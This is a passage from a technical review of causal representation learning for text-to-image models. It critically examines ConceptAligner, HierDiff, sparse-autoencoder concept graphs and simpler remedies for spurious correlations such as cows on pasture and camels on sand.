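In the first row, the animal word changes along with two visual concepts but has only two values when three are required, and there is no ground word to compare it with. In the third row, "cow" and "pasture" are the same kind of pair as "knight" and "horse". In the last row, the camels on pasture show that the ground can stay the same while the animal changes.

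The theorem assumes unlimited data, so its conclusion doesn't depend on how rare the exceptions are. Even if only one cow in a million stood on sand, the concepts would still be identifiable. A real model has to learn the distinction from limited data, and only the 100 exceptions in the thousand photographs provide evidence of it.

This limit is serious for spurious correlations because the guarantee is strongest where concepts already appear in many combinations and disappears where the correlation is perfect. In the MBZUAI article, the ConceptAligner researchers mention a related limit, which is that they cannot isolate a concept that never appears in the training data.

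### A peacock eating rice

A model that separates two concepts may still be unable to combine them in a new way. *Learning by Analogy* addresses this problem with the example of a model trained on images of peacocks and images of rice, but none of a peacock eating rice. If the training images include a chicken eating rice, the model can reuse what it learned about how a beak picks up a grain. It can learn the peacock's tail from ordinary pictures of peacocks.

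The composition theorem states when this works. Let d be the new combination, let z be any hidden variable in the picture, and let Pa(z) be the direct causes of z. The new combination works if, for every z, some combination d̃ in the training data satisfies

supp(Pa(z) | d) ⊆ supp(Pa(z) | d̃)

where supp means the set of values that can occur. In words, every low-level interaction in the new picture must have occurred somewhere in training, with at least the same range of inputs. Different interactions can come from different training pictures, which is why the chicken and the peacock can each contribute a part.

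Earlier theories of composition assumed that concepts affect separate pixels, or that their effects add up in simple ways. The penalty in CoInD likewise makes the effects of different attributes add up. But a peacock pecking at rice has to lower its head to the grain, so adding a picture of a peacock to a picture of rice would not produce the scene. The new theorem allows such interactions as long as the model has learned them elsewhere. Kong and colleagues also call the condition necessary, but the theorem covers only sufficiency.

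If the training images include no cows on sand, whether other images can make up for them depends on how the animal's traits interact with the ground. If the depth of a footprint depends only on the animal's weight and the ground, the model can learn what it needs from camels on sand, provided their weights cover the same range as those of cows. If the shape of the print depends on the foot, camels are not enough, because they have soft pads where cows have hooves. A few photographs of goats on sand might supply the missing information, since goats also have hooves.

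Spurious links make composition harder because more links mean more combinations that the training data must cover. If the true process had an arrow from the animal to the ground, the direct causes of the ground would include the pair "cow" and "sand", which no training picture covers. Without that arrow, the ground does not depend on the animal, so any training picture of sand provides the needed coverage.

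The theory describes each picture by a list of numbers, in which 0 means that a concept is absent. This assumption fits ordinary captions poorly. If someone captions a picture of a cow on grass "a cow", a literal reading of the caption would give "grass" a value of 0 even though much of the picture is grass.

### Captions that describe part of a scene

*SmartCLIP* (Xie et al.) treats incomplete captions as a normal part of the data. In its example, a picture shows a teddy bear on a chair with a pen. One caption mentions the bear and the pen, and another mentions the bear and the chair. Ordinary contrastive training tries to match the whole picture to both captions, so it may discard the pen and the chair because only one caption mentions each.

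SmartCLIP represents a caption as a *mask* m, a list of ones and zeros that selects the concepts it mentions:

z(text) = m ⊙ z(image)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. With the concepts in the order bear, chair, pen, the two masks are [1, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 0]. A network predicts the masks from the captions. Training minimizes the number of 1s in the masks while still requiring every picture to match its captions.

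The theorem guarantees that the model can recover, as a block, the concepts in any overlap or union of masks. The overlap here is the bear, even though no caption mentions only a bear. The union contains all three concepts, so none is lost. But with only these two captions, the model can't isolate the pen. It would need another caption, such as "a pen beside some paper", which overlaps with the first only in the pen.

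The main condition is that every mask has some chance of occurring with every possible picture content. Captions that state gender more often for female mechanics than for male ones still satisfy it, even though what they mention isn't random, because both rates are above zero. If people sometimes mention sand but never mention grass, a mask that includes the ground never occurs with a grassy picture, and recovery of the true concepts is no longer guaranteed. Xie and colleagues suggest writing more captions per image to fill such gaps.

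SmartCLIP found the right image for a long caption 98.7% of the time on one standard test, up from 78.2%. For short captions, the figure rose from 56.1% to 66.0%. These large gains in matching images to text don't show that the bear has its own variable, since a model could match captions very well even if its variables mix concepts.

Some captions are also wrong. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) describes imperfect captions with two quantities. *Selection bias* is the omission of certain concepts from the text, a narrower meaning than usual, and *perturbation bias* is the alteration of concepts that the text does mention. In the paper's example, each object has a shape, a colour and a size. If the captions omit the size and misstate the colour, the picture and the text reliably share only the shape. By the reasoning about shared blocks,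 contrastive training could then be expected to recover only the shape.

### Recovering only the concepts that matter

Most users want to control a few concepts and don't need every hidden variable behind a photograph. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that recovering only those concepts needs far less data than recovering every variable. They treat a concept as a direction a in a hidden space. How strongly an image expresses the concept depends only on how far the image's position z in that space lies along a, written ⟨a, z⟩.

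The data consist of one unfiltered collection and several filtered ones, such as all the images that someone has marked as dark red. Filtering for a value b changes the distribution of hidden variables from p(z) to something proportional to

q(b − ⟨a, z⟩) · p(z)

where q is a bell curve that allows for imprecise filtering. To recover n concepts, the theorem needs n + 2 collections, including the unfiltered one. Five concepts would take 7 collections. Recovering all the variables in a space with 1,000 dimensions would take about 1,000 under earlier theories.

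The formula also shows how a concept can be recovered despite a strong correlation. If we filter the thousand photographs for cows, 90% of those left show pasture. But the method learns from the ratio between the filtered and unfiltered distributions, which depends only on the animal because the filter keeps every cow and drops every camel, regardless of the ground they stand on.

Filtering recovers a concept only if the filter responds to nothing but that concept. If a filter for cows also responded to grass, the recovered "cow" would include some grass, a weakness that pseudo-labels share. The theorem also requires, for every pair of chosen concepts, a collection filtered for the first but not the second. If every knight came with a horse, filtering for knights and filtering for horses would give the same photographs.

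Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two to four chosen concepts out of three to eight hidden variables. The recovered values had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. They did not test it on photographs.

### Five controls in a light tunnel

All these guarantees assume that training finds the best possible solution and that the data meet the conditions. Kong and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning by Analogy* that the hidden graph is hard to check directly on real data. Practical systems also replace the theory's sparse links with something easier to compute. HierDiff, the generator based on *Learning by Analogy*, discourages overlap between the image regions that different phrases affect. *Beyond the Black Box* extracts its hierarchical concept graphs with sparse autoencoders, which limit how many features are active at once, not how many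 links each concept has. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) offers a general theorem for working out what guarantees such tools have.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three older methods, each from a different family, on a physical device whose true variables they knew. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarizers, filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them. Five controls determine the image: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. The researchers checked whether each method could recover these controls from the tunnel's images and sensor readings.

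None of the methods succeeded consistently. One of them uses collections of images in which the researchers have shifted one control at a time. Given 60,000 images, it recovered variables whose average correlation with the true controls was 0.285, compared with 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel. The method also tries to recover the causal graph between the controls, but it returned a very different graph each time the researchers ran it on the real images. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise, such as the flicker of the lights and errors in the camera's sensor. Most of the methods also failed on the simulated data, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

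Another method resembles learning from captions because it looks for what different views share. The views were camera images and groups of sensor readings. The method recovered the shared variables better than the private ones, but it could not separate the two polarizer angles, even though one view included a sensor reading that followed the second angle almost perfectly. This may be partly because the brightness of the image depends on the difference between the angles, so turning both polarizers together leaves it unchanged. Only a halo of reflections around the edge of the image shows the position of each polarizer.

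The experiment does not refute the theorems, which apply only when their assumptions hold. Gamella and colleagues tested none of the methods for captioned images described here, and they chose the values of the controls themselves, so they could not test assumptions about how causes behave in nature. They argue that a failure is still informative, because a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on more complicated ones. A captioned photograph involves many more than five variables, and nobody knows their true values.

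The tunnel's images did contain the missing information. When Gamella and colleagues trained a simple network on images labelled with the correct settings, it reliably recovered the colours and both angles from new images.

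## Do text-to-image models built on learned concepts respond more causally?

One research group, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, has built three systems based on the theory of recoverable concepts. Two of them, ConceptAligner and HierDiff, are text-to-image models, and the third extracts a graph of concepts from a model that is already trained. All three have produced some encouraging results, but most of the experiments measure how well the systems edit pictures or follow prompts. A model can improve at both without having learned fewer spurious correlations.

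### Two crowns and a shop sign

ConceptAligner addresses the unwanted changes that are common when users edit a picture by changing its prompt. MBZUAI gives the example of a user who asks for a crown on a dog and gets a different pose, a new background or even another dog. In a lay summary, Xie and colleagues describe the goal as changing one feature, such as the colour of someone's clothes, and preserving everything else.

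One cause of the problem is the text encoder. The numbers it produces for one word usually depend on the rest of the sentence, so replacing "diamond crown" with "flower crown" can also alter the numbers for "dog". ConceptAligner tries to separate them using four parts:

1. A *text network* condenses the text encoder's output into 64 text concepts.
2. An *image encoder* extracts a noise variable from the picture, which should hold everything that the text doesn't explain.
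3. A *concept network* turns text concepts into visual concepts. A mask removes some of the links between them, so that each text concept can influence only a limited set of visual ones.
4. A *diffusion transformer*, a diffusion model with a network design similar to that of large language models, draws the picture from the visual concepts instead of the original text encoding. The researchers adapted it using LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added weights.

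If the parts work as intended, replacing one crown with another changes only a few text concepts, and the mask keeps those changes from affecting the rest of the picture. The system learns the concepts from captioned images, so nobody has to label them.

MBZUAI reports that ConceptAligner beat Stable Diffusion 3.5 and six other generators on every measure of controllability. The test used 3,589 pairs of prompts, such as "a smiling dog" and "a surprised dog", from the image-editing benchmark Emu-Edit. In one example, an edit to the prompt replaced a Labrador's diamond crown with a flower crown. ConceptAligner changed only the crown, while the rival models altered a shop sign behind the dog.

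### Drift or correlation?

The prompt pairs test for spillover, but an unwanted change doesn't necessarily come from a spurious correlation. Flower crowns and shop signs have no obvious connection in photographs, so the models that repainted the sign were probably just unstable.

Suppose two models each replace a cow on grass with a camel 1,000 times, and each changes the ground in 300 of the pictures. The first model changes it to sand 290 times. The second produces sand, snow, gravel and tarmac about equally often. A measure of how much of the picture stays the same could give both models the same score, but only the first reproduces the correlation between camels and sand. To tell them apart, a tester would have to count how often each type of ground appears. A neutral edit, such as changing the cow's colour, would also help by showing how often the ground changes when the edit gives it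 no reason to.

The comparison with other generators is also limited because Stable Diffusion 3.5 and ConceptAligner differ in their training data and underlying networks as well as in their use of concepts. Any of these differences could explain the result. Isolating the effect of the concepts requires comparing ConceptAligner with a second copy of the same diffusion transformer, adapted on the same images but using the ordinary text encoding.

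Keeping the rest of a picture fixed can also conflict with matching the training data. In the thousand photographs of cows and camels, a model that matches the data must change the ground in at least 80% of edits from "a cow" to "a camel" if both prompts start from the same noise. This minimum also applies to ConceptAligner if it draws its noise variable the same way for every prompt. If the ground then changed in only 10% of edits, the share of pictures showing pasture could differ by at most 10 percentage points between cows and camels, compared with 80 points in the data. If half of all pictures still showed pasture, the rates would be about 55% for cows and 45% for camels.

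ConceptAligner could avoid this conflict by choosing the noise variable to suit the first prompt, so that "a cow" usually comes with grass, and then keeping that variable fixed during the edit. A tester could check whether cows usually come with grass by generating ordinary pictures of cows and counting how many show it. The prompt pairs don't measure this because they compare two pictures with each other rather than with the training data.

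MBZUAI also mentions that ConceptAligner struggles with celebrities because a star's hair, eyes and style form a single entangled concept, as in the example of the knight who always appears with a horse. It also has difficulty with very abstract prompts and with languages that have little training data.

### Three descriptions of one picture

HierDiff is based on the theory that a model can draw a peacock eating rice if its training images include a chicken doing so. Kong and colleagues observe that a diffusion model determines the broad contents of a picture while the noise is strong and adds details as the noise decreases, so they give the model more detailed text as it proceeds.

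Before generation begins, the language model Qwen2.5 splits the prompt into three descriptions of different objects. The image generator connects text to parts of the picture through *cross-attention*, which determines how strongly each word affects each region. HierDiff calculates this separately for the full prompt and for each description, then mixes the results:

A(t) = (1 − s) · A(full prompt) + s · [A₁ + A₂ + A₃]/3

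Here t is the noise level, which falls from T − 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), and s = cos(90° · t/(T − 1)). At the start, s is 0, so the full prompt has all the weight. The three descriptions have 71% of the weight halfway through and all of it at the end.

During training, a penalty discourages different descriptions from affecting the same part of the picture. For two maps H₁ and H₂ that record where each description has an effect, the penalty is

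D = 2 · Σ H₁H₂ / (Σ H₁ + Σ H₂),

with each sum running over all positions. If each description affects two quarters of the picture and they share one of them, D is 2 · 1/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If they share none, D is zero.

The theory requires few causal links between concepts, and the penalty approximates this by discouraging shared pixels, which is an imperfect substitute. A cow and the grass around it mostly occupy different pixels, so the penalty can be close to zero even if the model never draws one without the other. A beak has to touch the rice it picks up, so the penalty can also discourage a link that should be in the picture.

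The language model is also instructed to rewrite the descriptions so that they don't interact, which removes some of the interactions that the theory relies on. Given a peacock eating ice cream, it wrote that the peacock "is in the act of eating" and that the ice cream "is being visibly diminished". Only the full prompt still specifies that the peacock is eating the ice cream, and its influence fades as the details appear. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that very strong sparsity can harm scenes with many interacting objects, and in one of their examples the model left out a herb.

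The penalty could still help with overriding. For "a cow on sand", the description of the cow might pull the ground towards grass. The two descriptions would then overlap on the ground, which training would discourage. However, the descriptions have little weight at the beginning, contributing only 16% of the mixture when the noise level is at 90% of its maximum. By the time they matter more, the colour of the ground may already be set.

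### Where HierDiff's gains come from

Kong and colleagues built the smaller version of HierDiff from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested it on DPG-Bench, which has 1,065 long prompts that each involve several objects. HierDiff scored 79.28 overall, compared with 63.18 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 74.91 for ELLA, an earlier system based on the same model. Both HierDiff and ELLA use a more capable text encoder than the original.

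They also removed HierDiff's two main components in turn. The table gives scores for four of the benchmark's five categories. The "single prompt" version uses the full prompt at every step and has no overlap penalty. The next version adds the detailed descriptions, and the last also adds the penalty.

| Category | ELLA | HierDiff, single prompt | With descriptions | With descriptions and penalty |
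|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 84.03 | 85.15 | 83.09 | 85.77 |
| Entity | 84.61 | 84.95 | 86.44 | 85.15 |
| Relation | 84.03 | 86.29 | 87.14 | 86.82 |
| Other | 80.79 | 85.64 | 85.56 | 87.77 |

The single-prompt version beats ELLA in all four categories, although it has neither of the components that the theory inspired. On average, it accounts for about 70% of the full system's advantage. The most likely explanation is that HierDiff was trained on LayoutSAM, a dataset with descriptions of individual regions as well as captions for whole pictures.

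Adding the penalty raised the "global" and "other" scores by more than two points each but lowered the entity score by 1.3 points and the relation score by 0.3. According to the theory, sparse connections should make concepts easier to combine, so one would expect the penalty to help with entities and the relations between them. The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. Standard deviations over three runs ranged from about 0.5 to 2.5 points, so only the larger changes deserve much attention.

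The gains nearly disappeared in a larger model. When Kong and colleagues applied their method to SANA-1.5, a diffusion transformer with 4.8 billion parameters, its score rose from 84.7 to 84.9. FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, scored 84.8. The standard deviation between HierDiff's runs was 0.1, so the improvement over SANA-1.5 may be real, but it is tiny. It could also have come from 20,000 further training steps on LayoutSAM, without the new components. Kong and colleagues say only that the large model performs comparably to other large models.

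DPG-Bench comes closest to testing overriding, since its prompts specify what the picture should contain. Some go against common associations, such as one for a painting of a blue cow in a field of white flowers. A model that drew a brown cow would be overriding the prompt. But models also lose points for mistakes that may have nothing to do with correlations in the training data. In one example, the rival systems left out a black keyboard that a long prompt placed on a beige carpet.

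These tests also don't show that HierDiff can combine concepts it has never seen together. That would require prompts for combinations known to be absent from the training data, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already learned from a huge collection of web images. Kong and colleagues illustrate how the model separates concepts by showing where "chicken" and "rice" affect a picture, but in their theory the chicken eating rice is the familiar scene and the one with the peacock is new.

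HierDiff also depends on Qwen2.5, the language model that rewrites its prompts. In an evaluation by Claude 4, another language model, the rewrites kept the main concepts of 96 of 100 benchmark prompts. The rewriting is therefore fairly reliable, but some of HierDiff's success in separating objects may come from Qwen2.5, which can identify the objects in the text prompt before image generation starts.

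### A cat's face in three stages

The third system searches for concepts inside existing generators, mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kong and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal activations at each of three noise levels, numbered 899, 500 and 100. Each autoencoder represents the activations with a fixed number of active features. The PC causal discovery algorithm then builds a graph by connecting features that remain statistically linked after accounting for other features.

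In the graph for a cat, a feature from the noisiest stage covers the whole face. One from the middle stage covers the centre of the face, and two from the last stage cover the eyes and mouth. To change a feature, the researchers add its direction to the activations at the noise level where they found it. Turning up the whole-face feature changes the cat's facial features and fur, while turning up the eye feature changes only the shape and colour of the eyes.

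The features therefore serve as concept variables, but people must look at pictures to work out what each one means. Kong and colleagues warn that interpretations of sparse autoencoders can be subjective when no theory supports them.

Limiting the number of active features, instead of the number of links as the theory requires, can encourage the autoencoder to merge concepts. Suppose that for the thousand photographs it has separate features for cow, camel, pasture and sand. Every picture then needs two active features, one for the animal and one for the ground. Now add two combined features, "cow on pasture" and "camel on sand". The 900 typical pictures need only one feature each, and the 100 exceptions still need two, so the average falls to

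(900 × 1 + 100 × 2)/1,000 = 1.1.

An autoencoder that can activate only a fixed number of features at once can reconstruct the activations more accurately if it merges the animal and the ground into one feature, because this frees a feature for something else, such as the weather. The more strongly the animal and ground are correlated, the more often merging them frees a feature. Turning up the merged "cow on pasture" feature would then add grass along with the cow.

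Adjusting a feature that activates on cats' eyes might not change only the eyes, as Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues' results with CLIP features suggest, so researchers have to test each feature separately.

The graph's links need similar caution. The standard PC algorithm assumes that no hidden common cause affects the variables it examines. Location is such a cause in the thousand photographs, and no feature of the picture records it directly, so the algorithm would link the animal to the ground. The graph also describes what happens inside the generator, so if the generator has learned to put grass under cows, an accurate graph should contain that link. The method could therefore help find spurious correlations, but someone would still have to decide which links are spurious and remove them.

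### Switching features off

Kong and colleagues tested whether the three noise levels correspond to different levels of detail. They generated images from 10,000 prompts based on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, then switched off the most active feature at one noise level and compared the new image with the original. They also measured how much of the picture the most active feature covered in 1,000 samples.

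| Noise level | Area covered by top feature | Visual change after switching it off (LPIPS) | CLIP similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (little noise) | 27% | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.020 | 0.995 |
| 899 (mostly noise) | 53% | 0.220 | 0.948 |

Switching off a feature at the noisiest level changed the picture about 100 times as much as switching one off at the least noisy level. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that concepts form a hierarchy. However, a change made early in generation has many more steps to grow, so even a meaningless disturbance would probably have a larger effect at level 899 than at level 100. Removing a random direction of the same size at each level would show how much of the difference comes from timing alone.

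The experiment uses LPIPS to measure how much the picture changes, not which concepts change, so it doesn't test filling in, overriding or spilling over. LPIPS would increase if switching off the cow concept also removed the grass, but it would also increase if the cow moved across the field.

### Tabby cats, mountains and tree stumps

The editing experiments are more relevant because each has a specific goal. Kong and colleagues added tabby patterns to cats' faces and mountains to landscapes, and replaced rocks with tree stumps. They compared their method with ordinary prompting and with a sparse autoencoder that ignored the hierarchy. In the table, "preserved" is the edited picture's CLIP similarity to the original, and "matches text" is its similarity to the requested description. Higher is better for both.

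| Edit and measure | Ordinary prompt | Features without hierarchy | Features with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby pattern: preserved | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.93 ± 0.04 |
| Tabby pattern: matches text | 0.27 ± 0.00 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.01 |
| Mountains: preserved | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Mountains: matches text | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Tree stump: preserved | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
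| Tree stump: matches text | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.29 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.01 |

The arrows in the original table mark lower preservation scores as better, but this must be a mistake, since the accompanying text lists staying close to the original pictures as a strength of the method.

The hierarchical method preserved the original pictures best in all three tasks and matched the text at least as well as the alternatives. The clearest improvement was for mountains, where the preservation score rose from 0.84 to 0.91. The advantage over ordinary prompting was only 0.02 for the tabby pattern and 0.03 for the tree stump, and the error ranges overlap in every task. The differences could still be real if those ranges describe the variation between individual pictures, because an average over many pictures can be much more precise. But three edits are too few to establish a general advantage.

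These tasks measure only the total spillover. Adding mountains could also add snow, pine trees and a colder sky, which often appear with mountains in photographs. CLIP similarity combines all these changes, including the mountains themselves, into one number. A method that added smaller mountains could score higher because it changed the image less. To detect a spurious effect, the researchers would need to check the snow, trees and sky separately.

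Kong and colleagues also show edits that combine features from different levels. In one, they generate a new version of a cold drink and remove its ice cubes at the same time. Controlling the cup and the ice separately is useful, especially since the two often appear together, but these are selected examples without a success rate.

### Removing nudity

The largest effects came from using the features to remove nudity, which deliberately overrides the prompt. On P4D, a set of prompts designed to get past a model's safety measures, a detector found nudity in 98.7% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures before Kong and colleagues turned down the relevant features and 0.66% after. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed, with the Fréchet inception distance rising from 16.71 to 17.02, and pictures matched their prompts as well as before.

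The paper reports that its method achieved the best results on every benchmark, but its table contradicts this. On the Ring-A-Bell benchmark, an earlier method, MACE, had a lower average nudity rate (0.70% compared with 1.05%). Several methods also did better on UnlearnDiffAtk, though that column may contain errors, because each of seven competing methods has exactly the same figure there as on another benchmark, I2P.

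Suppressing a feature this thoroughly shows that it strongly affects the picture, but not that it represents nudity alone. Ordinary prompts seldom involve much bare skin, so testing on them wouldn't reveal whether the method also affects pictures of swimmers, babies or classical statues. If nudity and beaches occur together in the training images, suppressing a feature that represents both could remove nudity very well but also make beaches harder to draw.

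### Follow-up work

The three systems come from overlapping teams, and independent researchers do not appear to have replicated any of them. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar goal with a different system in *Bridging the gap to real-world language-grounded visual concept learning*. They note that earlier methods mostly handled a few predefined kinds of concept, such as colour and shape, in artificial images. Their method uses an existing vision-language model to find the kinds of concept relevant to each real photograph. This reduces the need to choose concepts in advance, but the vision-language model may introduce its own associations, as it may when used to propose a causal graph.

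The abstract of *Causal representation learning, causal generative AI, and beyond*, a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that recovering hidden causal variables can directly benefit generative AI, for example in image generation, image editing, and generating data beyond the range of the training set. The abstract presents no new experimental results.

### Planting a correlation

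A model can edit images or follow prompts well without being causally correct. An editing program could preserve a shop sign without representing any concepts, by copying back every original pixel outside the dog's crown. If the same program replaced a cow with a camel, it would correctly preserve the grass but wrongly preserve the cow's shadow. Similarly, a better text encoder can help a model include every object in a long prompt without changing which backgrounds it associates with each animal.

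A direct test would be to plant a known correlation in the training images and train two models on them, one with concept variables and one without. The models should have the same starting weights, captions, text encoder and amount of training. If one gets help from a language model, the other should too. The main experiments on HierDiff and the concept graphs include no such test, and neither Xie and colleagues' abstract nor MBZUAI's article describes one for ConceptAligner.

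The closest precedents are the two experiments with coloured digits, and their results differed. Gaudi and colleagues' method weakened the planted correlation in a generator, but it has no separate concept variables. De Felice and colleagues tested models with separate concept variables, but these were classifiers, and all of them failed.

The thousand photographs show which results such a test should look for. Suppose the captions name both the animal and the ground, and both models learn the data perfectly:

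| Request | Without concept variables | With separate variables for animal and ground |
|---|---|---|
| "a cow" | Pasture in 90% of pictures | Pasture in 90% of pictures |
| "a cow on sand" | Sand | Sand |
| Change "a cow" to "a camel", keeping the same noise | Ground changes in at least 80% of edits | Ground stays the same if its variable is held fixed |

With enough data, the two models differ only in the third row, and a user of the ordinary model could get the same result there by naming the ground in both prompts. Concept variables would be more likely to show an advantage if the researchers removed the 50 cows on sand. The second row would then test whether the model can produce a combination it has never seen, and an ordinary model might draw grass instead.

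The test wouldn't need many pictures. If the ordinary model drew the wrong ground in 30% of pictures and the model with concept variables did so in 20%, 500 pictures from each would be enough to distinguish the two rates. Training would take more resources, because a fair comparison would need several runs with concept variables and several without. Runs with the same setup can turn out differently, as they did in Park and colleagues' experiments with coloured circles.

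## How far do remedies without concept variables get?

Researchers can weaken a spurious correlation without giving the generator concept variables. They can change the training pictures or captions, rewrite the prompt, adjust the sampling, or have the model plan the picture before drawing it. Explicit concepts are worth their extra labels and assumptions only if they do better than these simpler remedies. Most remedies reduce overriding, where the picture contradicts the prompt. Fewer change what the model fills in when the prompt leaves something open, and hardly any deal with edits.

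### Repainting the birds

The most direct remedy is to remove the correlation from the data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) tested this on classifiers, either by discarding pictures from the common groups until all groups were the same size or by giving pictures from rare groups more weight. With the thousand photographs, discarding would leave 50 of each combination, or 200 in total. Weighting would keep all 1,000 but count each exception nine times.

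A generator trained on either version would no longer have to change the ground in at least 80% of edits from cow to camel. But half its cows would stand on sand, which few people who ask for "a cow" want.

If the data has too few exceptions, someone has to make more. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, do this with a method called Diffusion Driven Balancing. It uses a generator's pictures to repair a classifier. For photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, it works as follows:

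1. Stable Diffusion learns a new "word" for each kind of bird from 20 to 40 pictures.
2. The program selects the pictures that the existing classifier finds easiest, since these usually show a bird on its typical background.
3. A segmentation program outlines the bird, and Stable Diffusion repaints only that area as the other kind. A waterbird over water becomes a landbird over water.
4. The program discards likely failures. It keeps a picture only if the classifier has become less confident in the old label and the repainted area contributes enough to the new one.
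5. The classifier trains again on the original and repainted pictures together.

The researchers also tested the method on hair colour in CelebA and on MetaShift, where dogs tend to appear with benches and bikes, and cats with beds and sofas. The table gives accuracy in percent. The worst group is the combination of label and spurious feature on which a classifier is least accurate.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Worst group, best rival method | Average, before | Average, after |
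|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| CelebA | 42.2 | 85.8 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 87.3 |
| MetaShift | 67.0 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 73.9 | 81.3 |

The improvements over the original classifier are large, although average accuracy on CelebA fell by almost nine points. The generated pictures may not always be necessary, because the best competing method on Waterbirds did equally well by retraining only the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of real photographs.

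The method needs no background labels for the training pictures, but Yazdan Parast and colleagues used a validation set with such labels to tune it. It also requires knowing which part of the picture determines the label. Selecting easy pictures worked well for landbirds, where 1,292 of the 1,300 chosen had the usual background. It worked poorly for people without blond hair, because the data has almost as many women as men in that class. Repainting often failed too, and the program discarded about three quarters of the pictures in which it had changed a dog into a cat, often because the original dog was tiny or missing.

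The same approach could produce training data for a generator. Copying 400 photographs of cows on pasture and repainting the cows as camels, then doing the reverse with 400 photographs of camels on sand, would bring the total to 1,800 photographs, with 450 of each combination of animal and background. Yazdan Parast and colleagues did not try this. A generator trained on these pictures might also learn their errors, such as a camel with a cow's shadow, because the shadow can fall outside the repainted area.

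### Describing more of the picture

Developers can also keep the pictures and replace the captions. OpenAI popularized this with DALL-E 3 in 2023, and according to *i1* (2026), most text-to-image models since then have trained on captions written by other models. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes four kinds of captions: general descriptions, those for images that contain text, those that add background knowledge, and structured ones for complicated scenes such as diagrams.

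Fuller captions address the problem that people mention sand but not grass. If every caption names the ground, the model no longer has to treat "a cow" as a description of a cow on grass. It also gets 50 labelled examples of cows on sand instead of 40. This remedy changes the model itself and doesn't require anyone to list the correlations beforehand, but it can't add combinations that are missing from the pictures.

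Longer captions alone may not be enough. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) tested how well a model could recreate a picture from descriptions of different lengths. Longer prose made almost no difference, but adding named fields to a structured caption improved the results. That test used only one picture. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025) offers broader evidence. Its captions for 19 million images each describe the subject, setting, aesthetics and camera details, in that order. Models trained on these captions followed prompts better than models trained on shuffled versions.

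A "setting" field is a little like a concept variable, but it exists only in the caption. Nothing in the network prevents the words in that field from also affecting the generated animal.

Training on long captions creates a new problem, because users write short prompts. *i1* got its best results by training only on long captions and having a language model expand each prompt. The language model then determines many of the details. If it turns "a cow" into "a cow in a green meadow" 99 times in 100, nearly every picture will show grass, even if the image generator learned the 90% rate perfectly.

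*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found a similar problem with people. Generators that use a language model to interpret prompts matched the prompts better than other generators but produced more skewed demographics. Some of the skew came from system prompts, the language model's standing instructions for interpreting and expanding a request. Removing the system prompts weakened the gender associations in the encoded text. A stronger language model can therefore reduce overriding but make filling in worse.

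### Starting with a different prompt

*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that conflict with what a model associates with one of their words. For example, a model often draws a butterfly on a flower when the prompt asks for one in a bee's hive, and it draws a woman writing with a pen when the prompt asks for a dart. The researchers found that "writing" and "dart" both affected the area around the woman's hand, but "writing" had the stronger effect.

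Stage-Aware Prompting uses the fact that a diffusion model settles the layout before the details. Given the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model starts to draw a night scene because it associates howling wolves with the moon, and it cannot change the scene later. If the prompt first describes a dog and a bird at midday, the model lays out a daytime scene. The program then switches to the original prompt, and the dog and bird become a wolf and a bat.

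The language model GPT-4o writes up to three prompts for each request and sets when to switch between them. Its instructions assign the layout and main colours to the first three of 50 denoising steps, and the shape and position of objects to the next four. For "a cow on sand", a good opening prompt might be "a camel on sand", because the association between camels and sand would help produce the sand before the cow appears.

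The table compares this method with the unmodified models and with R2F, an earlier method that alternates between a rare description and a more common one. Whoops! has 500 prompts that defy common sense, Whoops-Hard contains 100 of the most difficult, and ContraBench has 40 new prompts. The scores are GPT-4o's ratings of each picture from 1 to 5, multiplied by 20.

| System | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
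|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with R2F | 83.5 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with staged prompts | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |
| FLUX.1 | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1 with staged prompts | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |

Staged prompts helped both models, but even the best results on the two harder sets scored only a little above 3 out of 5. GPT-4o both wrote the prompts and rated the pictures, which could favour the method. However, in a study with 61 participants, people also judged that the staged version matched the prompt better in 70% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 3 and 81% with FLUX.1.

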